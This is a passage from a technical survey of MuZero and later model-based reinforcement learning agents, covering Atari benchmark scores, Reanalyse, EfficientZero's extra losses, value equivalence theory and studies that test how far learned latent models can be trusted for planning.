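Atari scores are usually scaled so that a random player gets 0% and a human tester gets 100% in each game. After 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play, MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. R2D2, the best earlier agent, learned without a model and reached a median of 1,921% after 37.5 billion frames. MuZero beat it in 42 games. To see how much the training method contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pacman with R2D2's type of objective and no search. This network matched R2D2's result,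 but it learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was far lower.

In a few games MuZero learned almost nothing. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and 0 in Pitfall, where the human scored 6,464. In Venture it scored 0.4 against 1,188. Rewards in these games are rare, which is probably so damaging because an agent that never scores trains on reward targets of 0 and value targets that settle near 0. Networks that predict 0 everywhere fit these targets almost perfectly, and the search then has no differences in value to guide it. Exploration matters too, since R2D2 reached 2,061 in Montezuma's Revenge.

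### Reanalyse: fresh searches on old positions

Training in the 2019 runs on 20 billion frames used each position only 0.1 times on average, so most of the data was wasted. Using old positions more often creates a problem because their targets become outdated. The observations, actions and rewards in the buffer remain correct, but the search policies and average root values come from earlier, weaker networks.

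Reanalyse runs a new search from a stored position with the current networks and uses the result as the target, whereas ordinary replay reuses the old target. In the 2019 version, 80% of updates used a fresh search policy, and a recent copy of the networks supplied the value at the end of the n steps. Training used each position twice on average. To avoid overfitting the value, Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its weight in the loss to a quarter and shortened n from 10 to 5. With 200 million frames per game, this version reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier agent at that budget.

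The amount of reanalysis is adjustable. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, define the Reanalyse fraction as the share of targets that come from stored positions and not from new play. They kept the total computation constant and varied only this fraction:

| Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
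| 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 20 million | 127% | 451% |

The last row used a Reanalyse fraction of 99.5%. The rise from 731% to 1,006% at 200 million frames came mainly from a newer network design and optimizer, not from Reanalyse itself.

Old data is a problem mainly for the value target, because an older policy earned its n rewards. The policy target comes from a fresh search, so it is valid regardless of which policy chose the recorded action, and the reward depends only on the state and the action. Using only the fresh root average as the value target avoids the old rewards, but at 20 million frames this lowered the median score from 127% to 115%, so the old rewards were still more useful than the model's estimate.

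### Learning from a fixed data set

At a Reanalyse fraction of 100%, the agent, called MuZero Unplugged, never plays and learns only from recordings. Its main test used a public collection of 200 million frames from each of 46 Atari games, recorded from an agent called DQN. On a scale where DQN's own score is 100%, MuZero Unplugged reached a median of 265%, compared with 156% for the best rival method and 54% for a network that imitated the recorded actions. It equalled or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games, with the same settings as for online play.

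The same experiments tested the effect of unroll length during training. Three agents learned their policy by imitation and acted by picking the action with the highest predicted value, looking at most one step ahead. The median score was 92% with no unroll in training, 105% with one step, and 159% with five. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the longer unroll acts as an extra task that improves the latent states.

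In tasks with continuous actions, Sampled MuZero's policy would almost never propose the recorded actions at the start of training, so the agent could not learn about them. MuZero Unplugged therefore added the recorded action to those sampled at the root of the search, with a prior of 25%. Its mean score on nine control tasks was then 602, against 487 for the best of four other methods. But on one simple task with only 40 recorded episodes, it scored 343 and another method scored 869, because MuZero Unplugged's model and value function overfitted.

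Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argue that such failures are inherent in deep search on fixed data. Once a simulation leaves the region that the recordings cover, g and f extrapolate, each further step compounds the error, and no new play corrects it. In three small test environments, MuZero Unplugged performed poorly when it had only 1% of the data, and also when it combined many simulations with a deep search. Limiting the depth recovered much of the performance lost to deep search.

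Liu and colleagues' method looks only one step ahead with the learned model and adds a term that favours recorded actions the model rates above average. On 12 Atari games, its mean score over the middle half of the results was 194%, against 151% for MuZero Unplugged. It reached 150% in 1 hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. Both programs were scaled down for the comparison, so the margin may not hold at full size. The result still suggests caution about using full search with a small fixed data set, since MuZero Unplugged's search used far more computation and produced worse targets.

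### EfficientZero's additional losses

Even with Reanalyse, MuZero learns poorly from little data. The usual test is Atari 100k, in which an agent learns each of 26 games from 100,000 actions (400,000 frames, or about two hours of play). Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, ran MuZero with Reanalyse on it and got a median of 23% of the human score. They identified three weaknesses in MuZero, and their program EfficientZero adds a remedy for each.

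The first weakness is the missing link between latent states and observations. After an action, there are two ways to get a latent state for step t + 1. One can apply g to the latent state at t, or one can wait for the real observation and apply h to it. Both should describe the same situation, but MuZero never compares them. EfficientZero's consistency loss pulls the first towards the second at each of the five unrolled steps:

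ℓ = −cos( stop[P₁(h(oₜ₊ₖ))], P₂(P₁(sᵏ)) )

P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. "Stop" means that no gradient passes through that side, so the prediction moves towards the encoding and not the reverse. Without this stop, the networks could minimize the loss by giving every observation the same encoding. The consistency loss has a weight of 2, against 1 for the policy and 0.25 for the value. It also carries much more information than the reward, which is one number and often 0, whereas EfficientZero's latent state has 64 × 6 × 6 = 2,304 numbers.

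The second weakness is reward prediction. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame on which the point is lost. MuZero has to predict that frame correctly, and its errors add up along a simulation. EfficientZero instead predicts the sum of the rewards so far, called the value prefix, which is all the search needs. It does this with a recurrent network that takes the unrolled latent states in order. On a fixed set of Pong recordings, predicting single rewards gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the value prefix gave a much lower error on new data after five steps.

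The third remedy is to use fewer of the stale recorded rewards in the value target as a position ages. EfficientZero starts with five steps of rewards and drops one for every 30,000 training steps of age, down to a minimum of one. A fresh search then estimates the value of the position reached after the last recorded reward. The target for a position 65,000 steps old therefore contains three recorded rewards. In the game Up N Down, this correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

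Ye and colleagues removed the remedies one at a time and measured the scores, as fractions of the human score:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| without value correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero with Reanalyse | 0.562 | 0.227 |

The consistency loss matters most. Without it, the score fell in 21 of the 26 games, including from 20.1 to −1.5 in Pong and from 25,558 to 2,066 in Asterix. Small differences mean little with three training runs per game, but these drops are large. With more training data, the ranking changes. The consistency loss still speeds up training, the value prefix helps mainly at the start, and the value correction is unnecessary.

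Ye and colleagues tested what the consistency loss does to the latent states by freezing the trained networks and training a decoder to redraw the screen from the latent state. The decoder could redraw the screen from the output of h whether or not the agent had trained with the loss, but from the output of g only if the agent had. So without the loss, g produced a different kind of latent state from h, and f had to handle both. The loss has a drawback where memory matters, because it ties each latent state to the encoding of a recent observation. *UniZero* (2024) argues that this weakens the role of the wider history.

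### Small data budgets since 2024

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this design to continuous actions, using a form of Gumbel search with 32 simulations. It also changed the value target again. For older positions, the target is the average return over all simulations of a fresh search, with no recorded rewards. Early in training, and for recent positions, the program keeps the n-step target, because the searched value's error grows with the model's error. This fits the 2021 finding that a pure search target did worse overall, since *EfficientZero V2* uses that target only for data whose recorded rewards are least reliable.

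Wang and colleagues report the following fractions of the human score on Atari 100k. BBF learns without a model, and DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences that its model generates.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.120 | 0.490 |
| EfficientZero | 1.945 | 1.090 |
| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.428 | 1.286 |

The median is a better guide than the mean here because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two fifths of EfficientZero V2's mean. It scored 13.8 and 12.4 times the human level in those games, and it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. On 20 control tasks from camera images, its mean was 726, against 499 for DreamerV3. On the same tasks with direct readings of the robot's state, it roughly matched the best rival, scoring 723 against 741. Its lead over other agents narrowed with more data.

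In 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art on Atari 100k. Some later work has tried to train one model for all the games instead of raising the score in each. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% of the human score for a single model, compared with 114% for its rerun of STORM, an earlier agent. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which builds on MuZero, treats the performance of agents trained on one game each as an upper bound for its multi-game planner.

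The newest agents without tree search score higher than EfficientZero V2 in some games and far lower in others. *NASDAQ* (2026), which adds a learned dynamics model to Q-learning, scored 1,781 in Chopper Command, against 1,197 for EfficientZero V2, but 17 against 400 in Breakout and 1,320 against 61,810 in Asterix. An enlarged ensemble version of BBF in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored 292 against EfficientZero V2's 185 in Amidar, but 1,204 against 1,558 in Alien. Such comparisons across papers are rough. DreamerV3's Breakout score, for example, is 31 in Wang and colleagues' table and 10 in the *NASDAQ* paper's. EfficientZero V2 still appears to be the strongest planner of MuZero's type when trained on two hours of play.

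EfficientZero V2 has not solved the problem of rare rewards. The 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, but they do include Freeway and Private Eye, where rewards are also rare. EfficientZero V2 scored 0 in Freeway, compared with 29.6 for the human tester, and 100 in Private Eye, compared with 69,571.

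## What the training objective requires of the latent state

The training objective requires only that MuZero's latent state let the networks predict rewards, values and search policies along a sequence of actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

The rules MuZero invents can still be bad for planning. Judging them requires an exact condition for when a model that misrepresents the environment is still adequate for planning, and that condition depends on which policies the planner will evaluate.

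### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, which performs one step of lookahead. It takes a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to every state, and produces a new function:

Bπ[v](s) = Σ π(a|s) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and R, T and γ are the environment's expected rewards, transition probabilities and discount, as before.

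A learned model has its own rewards R̂ and transitions T̂, and putting them into the formula gives the model's operator, B̂π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

B̂π[v] = Bπ[v] for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

The model may be wrong about anything these equations don't constrain. Adding policies or functions adds equations, so fewer models satisfy them all, and only the true model satisfies them for every policy and every function. Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set of remaining models shrinks. In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. With four independent policies, 50 independent functions leave at most 20,000 of them, and 100 leave none.

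### Two rooms that look different

Suppose a game starts in either a red room or a blue room, and each has two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a hall, where the agent collects a reward of 2 and the game ends. The right door ends the game with a reward of 5 in the red room and 0 in the blue room. The discount is 0.9.

Under the policy "always left", the hall has a value of 2 and both rooms have a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. A model can therefore give both rooms the same latent state and still correctly predict a reward of 1, then 2, and a value of 2.8. Its prediction for the right door can be any number, because the policy never opens that door.

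If Π also contains the policy "always right", a model that merges the rooms is no longer value equivalent. The red room is worth 5 under this policy and the blue room 0, but a single latent state can have only one prediction for the right door. The reward the agent loses depends on the data. If the recordings contain the right door equally often in both rooms, the prediction settles at 2.5, which is below 2.8, so the search always goes left and the agent loses 2.2 in the red room. If they contain the right door only in the red room, the prediction is 5, so the search always goes right and the agent gets 0 in the blue room instead of 2.8.

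The best door differs between the two rooms, so MuZero's policy target could train the model to represent them differently. But a search must first find the difference, and a search from the merged latent state gives the same result in both rooms.

### Proper value equivalence

The one-step definition has an awkward feature, which is that 𝒱 may contain functions that have nothing to do with reward. If the hall has a flickering lamp, a function equal to 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise forces the model to predict the lamp. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this by using only the value functions of policies. The value function Vπ is the fixed point of the Bellman operator, which means that Bπ[Vπ] = Vπ, and applying Bπ over and over to any function converges to it. A model is proper value equivalent for the policies in Π if

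V̂π = Vπ for every π in Π

where V̂π is the value of π computed entirely inside the model. An equivalent condition is B̂π[Vπ] = Vπ, so the true values are also fixed points of the model's operator. No policy's value depends on the lamp, so the model can give it any behaviour.

Many models can qualify even when Π contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues drew one at random for a small grid of four connected rooms, and it made diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. Every policy still had its correct value because the errors in the transitions cancelled out.

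A model that is proper value equivalent for all deterministic policies, meaning that it assigns each of them its true value, guarantees optimal planning. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the best deterministic policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. Such a model may still assign wrong values to some stochastic policies. When Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of their models, training for deterministic policies alone led to better plans than training for all policies, because more of the models that could be represented met the weaker requirement.

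They also argue that optimal planning cannot be guaranteed for any larger class of models without further knowledge of the environment. If Π omits even one deterministic policy, that policy might be the only optimal one, and a model that misjudges it might rank another first. But checking every policy is infeasible, because even 100 states and 4 actions give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies.

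### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues connect this theory to a simplified version of MuZero's loss. For a state sₜ it is

ℓ(sₜ) = Σ (zₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ)² + Σ (uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ)²

with both sums running from k = 0 to K. As before, z is the value target, u the observed reward, and v and r the model's predictions. If a single policy π produced the data, then

C · E[ℓ] ≥ ‖Vπ − B̂π⁽ᴷ⁾[Vπ]‖²

On the left, E averages over the states that π visits. On the right, B̂π⁽ᴷ⁾ is the model's operator applied K times, and the double bars denote the root mean square over the same states. The right-hand side therefore measures how far K steps inside the model move the true values. This distance is zero for a proper value equivalent model. A model with zero loss is value equivalent for π.

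When the loss is above zero, the strength of the guarantee depends on the constant C = a(a + K + 2), where a = γᴷ(g + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ), n is the number of real rewards in the value target, and g is a smoothness constant of at least 1. With MuZero's Atari settings (K = 5, n = 10, γ = 0.997) and g = 1, C is about 4,760, so an average loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the root mean square error is below about 6.9 points. In an environment with random outcomes, the loss never reaches zero, so the bound never becomes tight.

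The derivation makes several assumptions, and MuZero's training meets few of them:

- The loss uses squared errors and has no policy term. MuZero trains on compressed values with cross-entropy. Grimm and colleagues consider this difference inessential, but the compression does bias values when returns vary by chance.
- The value at the root of the search equals the network's own value. MuZero searches because the two differ.
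- The largest value error in any state is at most g times the average error. A rarely visited state with a large error makes g enormous.
- All data come from the policy π. MuZero's replay buffer mixes games from many recent versions of the agent.

The last assumption matters most, but meeting it would not be enough, because the bound covers one policy and the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering every deterministic policy. Search is meant to improve on the policy that produced the data, so it has to evaluate policies that the data do not contain. In the two-room example, an agent that has only ever gone left can reach zero loss even if its latent state merges the rooms.

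Grimm and colleagues tried to widen Π by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a value loss for each. In a version of MuZero without a replay buffer, trained on 500 million frames in each of the 57 Atari games, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) concluded in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the model should be least reliable for policies unlike those that collected its data, and their measurements on trained agents support this.

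Varied data may not solve the problem either. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes a deterministic game of H steps with two buttons, L and R, in which only the last press counts. L earns 1 and R earns 0. Jiang compares the correct model with a wrong one whose state records every press. The wrong model predicts the same rewards as the real game, except that it predicts 100 when all H presses are R. Random play produces that sequence once in 2ᴴ games on average, or about once in a million for 20 steps. Until it occurs, both models have the same reward loss, and a planner using the wrong one would press R twenty times and earn nothing. A loss on the predicted next state would reveal the error after a few presses. Further play would also correct this overestimate, as it does others.

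### Value-aware losses and random outcomes

Chance causes a different problem when the model itself is stochastic. In another of Jiang's examples, the first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability, whichever button the player presses. In A, left earns 1 and right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The data come from random play.

The true model also draws A or C, but its draw is independent of what happened in the recorded game. Its predicted reward is therefore wrong by 1 half the time, which gives an average squared error of ½. A false model that always moves to a third state, B, where both buttons earn ½, is always wrong by ½, so its squared error is only ¼. Training on this loss therefore favours the false model, even though it values the policy "left in A, right in C" at ½ when that policy earns 1 in the real game.

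*λ-models* (2023) proved that MuZero's joint training of model and value function is biased in stochastic environments, even when the true environment is among the models it can learn. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to an extra term that appears in the expected loss when the model is stochastic. This term is the variance of the values that the model samples, so training favours models with too little randomness. In Jiang's game it is the additional ¼.

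The variance comes from the model, so the program can estimate it from two or more samples and subtract it. With the same subtraction on Jiang's rewards, both models have a loss of ¼. The false model no longer has the lower loss, but the loss still can't distinguish the two, because they predict the same average reward for any fixed pair of button presses. Their predictions differ only for a policy that looks at the state before choosing. To separate them, the loss has to use the value function of such a policy, which is 1 in A and C but ½ in B.

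A second bias affects the values even if the stochastic model is perfect. If a move can lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 100, the model may sample one while the recorded game went to the other. Training then pulls the value of the sampled state towards the target from the recorded state, and both values drift towards 50. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function separately with a standard loss.

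MuZero's own model is deterministic, which avoids both biases. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic latent model can be value equivalent in a random environment, at least for one step, if the states form a connected space and values vary continuously over it. For example, if two equally likely outcomes are worth 0 and 100, some state must be worth 50, and the model can move there. The proof does not show that training will find such a model.

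A consistency loss like EfficientZero's can conflict with the value loss. If it uses squared distance, it pulls the predicted latent state towards the average of the encoded outcomes, and the value of that average state may differ from the average value of the outcomes. Suppose the latent state is a single number z and its value is z². Outcomes of 1 and −1 are both worth 1, but their average, 0, is worth 0. The two losses agree only if the value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

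In tests on simulated robots, the correction clearly improved agents trained with the MuZero-style loss on humanoid tasks but made less difference on dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues think that a stochastic model makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

### Should the latent state also predict observations?

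If the loss constrains the latent state too little, one remedy is to make the state predict more. Agents of the Dreamer family train a decoder to reconstruct each observation so that, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), all the information in the observation has to pass through the latent state. Defenders of reconstruction argue that it produces features rich enough for control. It also provides a training signal from every frame, even when the reward is zero.

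There is also a theoretical argument for predicting states. If nearby states have similar values, a model that predicts the next state accurately must also predict its value accurately. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this to random outcomes. If no value function changes by more than L per unit of distance, the squared value error for any of them is at most L²W², where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. The argument depends on choosing a distance under which values change slowly. In Pong, a ball that just hits the paddle and one that just misses it differ by a few pixels but have very different values, because the miss loses the point.

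The argument against a decoder is that it wastes capacity on irrelevant detail, and *R2-Dreamer* (2026) repeats it. Schrittwieser and colleagues extend the argument to models that predict future latent states. They add that an agent that learns its representation, model and planner separately cannot shape the representation and model to suit the planner. Grimm and colleagues (2020) prove that fitting observed transitions by maximum likelihood can fail to find a value equivalent model even when the network could represent one. In their experiments, which used data from random play in a grid of four rooms, a game of catch and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better plans than those trained by maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was limited.

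*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* proves that, in linear systems with noisy, partial observations and quadratic costs, an agent can find a near-optimal controller from a finite amount of data by predicting only costs, never observations. Its second part shows that the coordinates of the latent state can become misaligned under MuZero-style training, which is a reason to predict costs several steps ahead. Nobody has extended these guarantees to games like Atari.

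In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) rank latent states by what they can predict. A state that predicts observations and rewards can also predict the next latent state, and one that predicts rewards and the next latent state can also give the optimal values, but neither implication holds in reverse. They place EfficientZero in the middle of this ranking, while MuZero's loss ensures only that the state can predict values and rewards. They then compared the kinds of latent state by training agents with each, using the same algorithm and no planning.

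Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 dimensions of pure noise to the inputs of simulated robots. Agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted latent states, as the capacity argument implies. But agents trained on values alone did worst, although they had no need to predict the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks that give a reward only on completion, observation prediction did best, latent prediction came second and values alone came last. Ni and colleagues recommend predicting observations when rewards are sparse and latent states when the input is noisy. None of their tests used camera images, where the capacity argument should be strongest.

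Results from 2026 are mixed too. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot's policy improved more when its world model kept the decoder, whereas an earlier system, LeWorldModel, had planned better without one. The paper attributes this difference to planning benefiting from compact states and policy learning from richer ones. MuZero uses the same latent state for both, so this explanation does not establish whether a decoder would help it. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) replaces the decoder with a prediction of the next observation's encoding. On tasks that test memory and navigation, its agent beat DreamerV3, which has a decoder, at equal size and compute.

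Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a latent state. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that latent states for forecasting and for decision-making need different tests. An inability to reconstruct the screen from MuZero's latent state is therefore not evidence that MuZero plans badly. *VPFlow* (2026) reports an agent that reached its goals despite large errors in its predicted latent states.

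The case for a richer latent state is stronger if the model has to serve more than one task. A model that merges the red and blue rooms is useless for a new task that rewards finding red paint. Training on many tasks can supply the missing information without a decoder. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that accurate action values for a rich enough set of goals uniquely determine the true model of the environment. In a four-room grid, one goal was enough to recover the transitions almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. It took 4 goals with random gusts of wind and 20 with random teleporting.

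## Testing how far a trained model can be trusted

According to the theory of value equivalence, MuZero's model should be most reliable for the policy that collected its data, but the theory doesn't predict how large a trained agent's errors will be. Several groups have measured these errors by comparing predicted rewards with real ones, decoding latent states into images, giving agents more or less search than usual, and changing the task after training. In nearly all of these tests, the agent can see the full state and chance plays little part, so the results are a best case. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to do better with random outcomes or hidden information.

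### Value error by horizon and by policy

In 2023, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved the networks at many points during training.

Their test starts from a real state and a sequence of m actions. It encodes the state with h, applies g along the actions, and compares the predicted rewards with those that the same actions earn in the real environment:

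error = | Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ |, with both sums running from k = 0 to m − 1

Here r is a real reward and r̂ is a predicted one. The formula leaves out the value that f predicts for the last state, so it measures only h and g. To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would produce and then took the absolute value of that average, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

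The easiest case is the agent's own behaviour policy, which produced the training data. The horizon went up to the length of the training unroll, 10 steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon in all three environments, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for this policy and within the number of steps it was trained on.

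To test unfamiliar behaviour, He and colleagues tried every sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole (256 from each state) and every sequence of 4 in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in every environment and at every stage of training. The trend seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the policy settled on fewer actions.

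No sensible player would choose most of those sequences, so a further test used only policies that the agent had adopted during training. A model saved at one stage predicted the rewards of the same agent's policies from all the other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This is a serious problem for planning, because deeper search will not find a better policy that the model misjudges. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

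A large value error does not always lead to a bad decision, because a planner only needs to rank its options correctly. Suppose three action sequences are worth 10, 8 and 3. A model that predicts 15, 13 and 8 is wrong by 5 every time and still picks the best sequence. A model that predicts 8.5, 9 and 3 has an average error of only 0.83, but it picks the sequence worth 8 and loses 2 points. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) applies this distinction to simulated control tasks. One of its measures, fixed-pool regret, is how much further from the goal the model's top-rated action sequence ends than the best sequence in a fixed set of candidates. The value error that He and colleagues measured can't show whether a model's errors change its decisions, so it is important that they next ran a search with the model and counted the reward.

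### Search with and without the policy prior

To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and instead estimated the value of each new node with random rollouts inside the model. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They compared the learned model with the true simulator, and the agent's policy prior with a uniform prior that gives every action the same probability.

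With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but it needed more simulations than search in the true simulator and still scored well below it. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. With the agent's own prior, search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the true simulator did. In Breakout, more simulations raised the score, but never above that of the prior alone.

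He and colleagues then examined which actions the search visited in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. With the uniform prior, more of the visits went to actions that the agent's own prior rates as unlikely, and the model's value error along those paths was larger. The prior saves simulations in both AlphaZero and MuZero, but in MuZero it therefore also keeps the search in the region where the model is accurate.

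This test was harsh because a rollout in Lunar Lander could apply g more than a hundred times in a row after training on 10 steps. In an ordinary MuZero search, each simulation calls g once and then takes a value from f. The failures show that the model cannot replace a simulator, but they are weaker evidence of how a complete agent plays. In the same study, complete agents with their value networks scored substantially higher with search than without it throughout training.

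The value network has a similar weakness. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before it goes deeper. Their version ignored the prior and passed the highest value it found back to the root. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the program used the true simulator in place of g. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, five simulations try each of the five actions once, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. It did much worse than an agent that followed the prior. The simulator makes no errors, so the fault lay in the values that f gave to actions the policy seldom takes. Taking the maximum probably made things worse, because it favors overestimates, whereas MuZero's usual search averages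 the values it finds.

Planners that learn from fixed recordings face the same danger. *VPFlow* restricts what the search can propose. It trains a policy, partly by imitation, to turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. The planner then searches over the noise, so its candidates stay close to the recorded behaviour. On 17 data sets with direct readings of the state, the agent reached its goals 63.2% of the time, against 32.9% for the strongest non-hierarchical agent without a model. On 13 data sets with camera images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. The agents also differed in how they learned values, so the restricted search accounts for only part of the gap.

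### Decoding the latent state

To find out what the model gets wrong, one has to examine its latent states, because the mistakes cannot be identified from an error figure. This is easiest in a very small environment.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, used Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its state is only two numbers, the car's position and velocity, and their agents had latent states of 4 or 8 numbers. They plotted the latent state that h produced for every real state. To a large extent the plot reproduced the true two-dimensional map, although the loss never required it, but with some parts stretched and others compressed. Some real states lie next to each other on the map but have very different values, because the car cannot get directly from one to the other. These ended up far apart in the latent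 space.

They then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. They encoded every observation with h for the first path, and for the second they encoded only the starting observation and applied g repeatedly with the same actions. The two paths did not overlap, and the one from g went through a completely different region. This happened repeatedly across experiments.

Such drift does not prove that planning will fail, because f may predict correct values in both regions. de Vries and colleagues tested this by "blindfolding" their agents, which received real observations only at fixed intervals and relied on g in between. All the agents still solved Mountain Car with one observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled g for only 3. Performance fell with longer gaps, except in one variant that still solved the task with 200 steps between observations. That variant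 had a latent state of 4 numbers and an extra loss that pulled the output of g towards that of h, much like the consistency loss that EfficientZero introduced later. Each variant had only one run in this test, so their ranking is uncertain, but the result at 10 steps held for all of them.

The extra loss also made agents learn Mountain Car faster, and a decoder loss helped less. Neither helped in Cart Pole, where MuZero solved the task about 75% of the time and an AlphaZero-style agent with the true simulator solved it consistently. De Vries and colleagues suspect that such losses help mainly when rewards are rare.

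*VPFlow* suggests that drift is not a fault in itself. Its latent prediction error was orders of magnitude larger than that of a version trained to predict states, yet reducing the error lowered the success rate, the opposite of the Mountain Car result. One likely reason is that *VPFlow* trains the value at every imagined step on an exact return, calculated from the number of recorded steps to the goal, whereas MuZero's rewards in Mountain Car are rare, so an extra loss gives the networks information they would otherwise lack.

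#### Pictures from board games and Atari

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of a decoder to larger games, training it together with MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder changed playing strength only moderately. The Go agent was 89 Elo points stronger with it, which corresponds to winning about 63% of games against the version without it. The Breakout agent scored 359 with the decoder and 383 without. But the decoder's loss also shaped the latent states, so the decoded pictures show what MuZero's latent state can hold when it is trained to encode the observation. The latent state of an ordinary MuZero, which is not trained to do this, may hold less.

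Given the output of h, the decoder placed the stones correctly in positions like those of recent training games. In the Atari games it drew the outlines but made mistakes with small moving objects, omitting the ball in Breakout and blurring the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. In every game, its reconstructions were worse for positions from the very beginning of training, which the final agent no longer reached.

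Guei and colleagues found a larger difference between board games and Atari when they decoded the output of g into images. In Go and Gomoku, the images were good after a few steps but blurred after 20. Even when g ran all the way from the opening position, the decoded games stayed close to the real ones in a plot of their principal components. In the Atari games, only unrolls of five steps, the length used in training, stayed close.

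A search also visits positions that could never arise, and Guei and colleagues decoded some of these from a Gomoku search tree. The decoded board became blurred if a simulation put a stone on an occupied point or kept playing after somebody had won. The predicted values were much more reliable. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues also continued 500 finished games for 100 imaginary moves each, and the value stayed accurate for about the first 10. This accuracy makes it harmless for the search to continue past the end of a game, which happens more often late in a game and in larger trees.

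#### How averaging hides errors

Guei and colleagues argue that the search makes up for errors in g by averaging. If the true value of an action is μ and the estimate from visit i has an error δᵢ, the average after n visits is

Q = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Suppose the action is worth 0.4 and four visits return 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The estimates are off by 0.2 on average, but their mean is exactly 0.4. If all four were too high by 0.2, their mean would be too, and more visits would not help.

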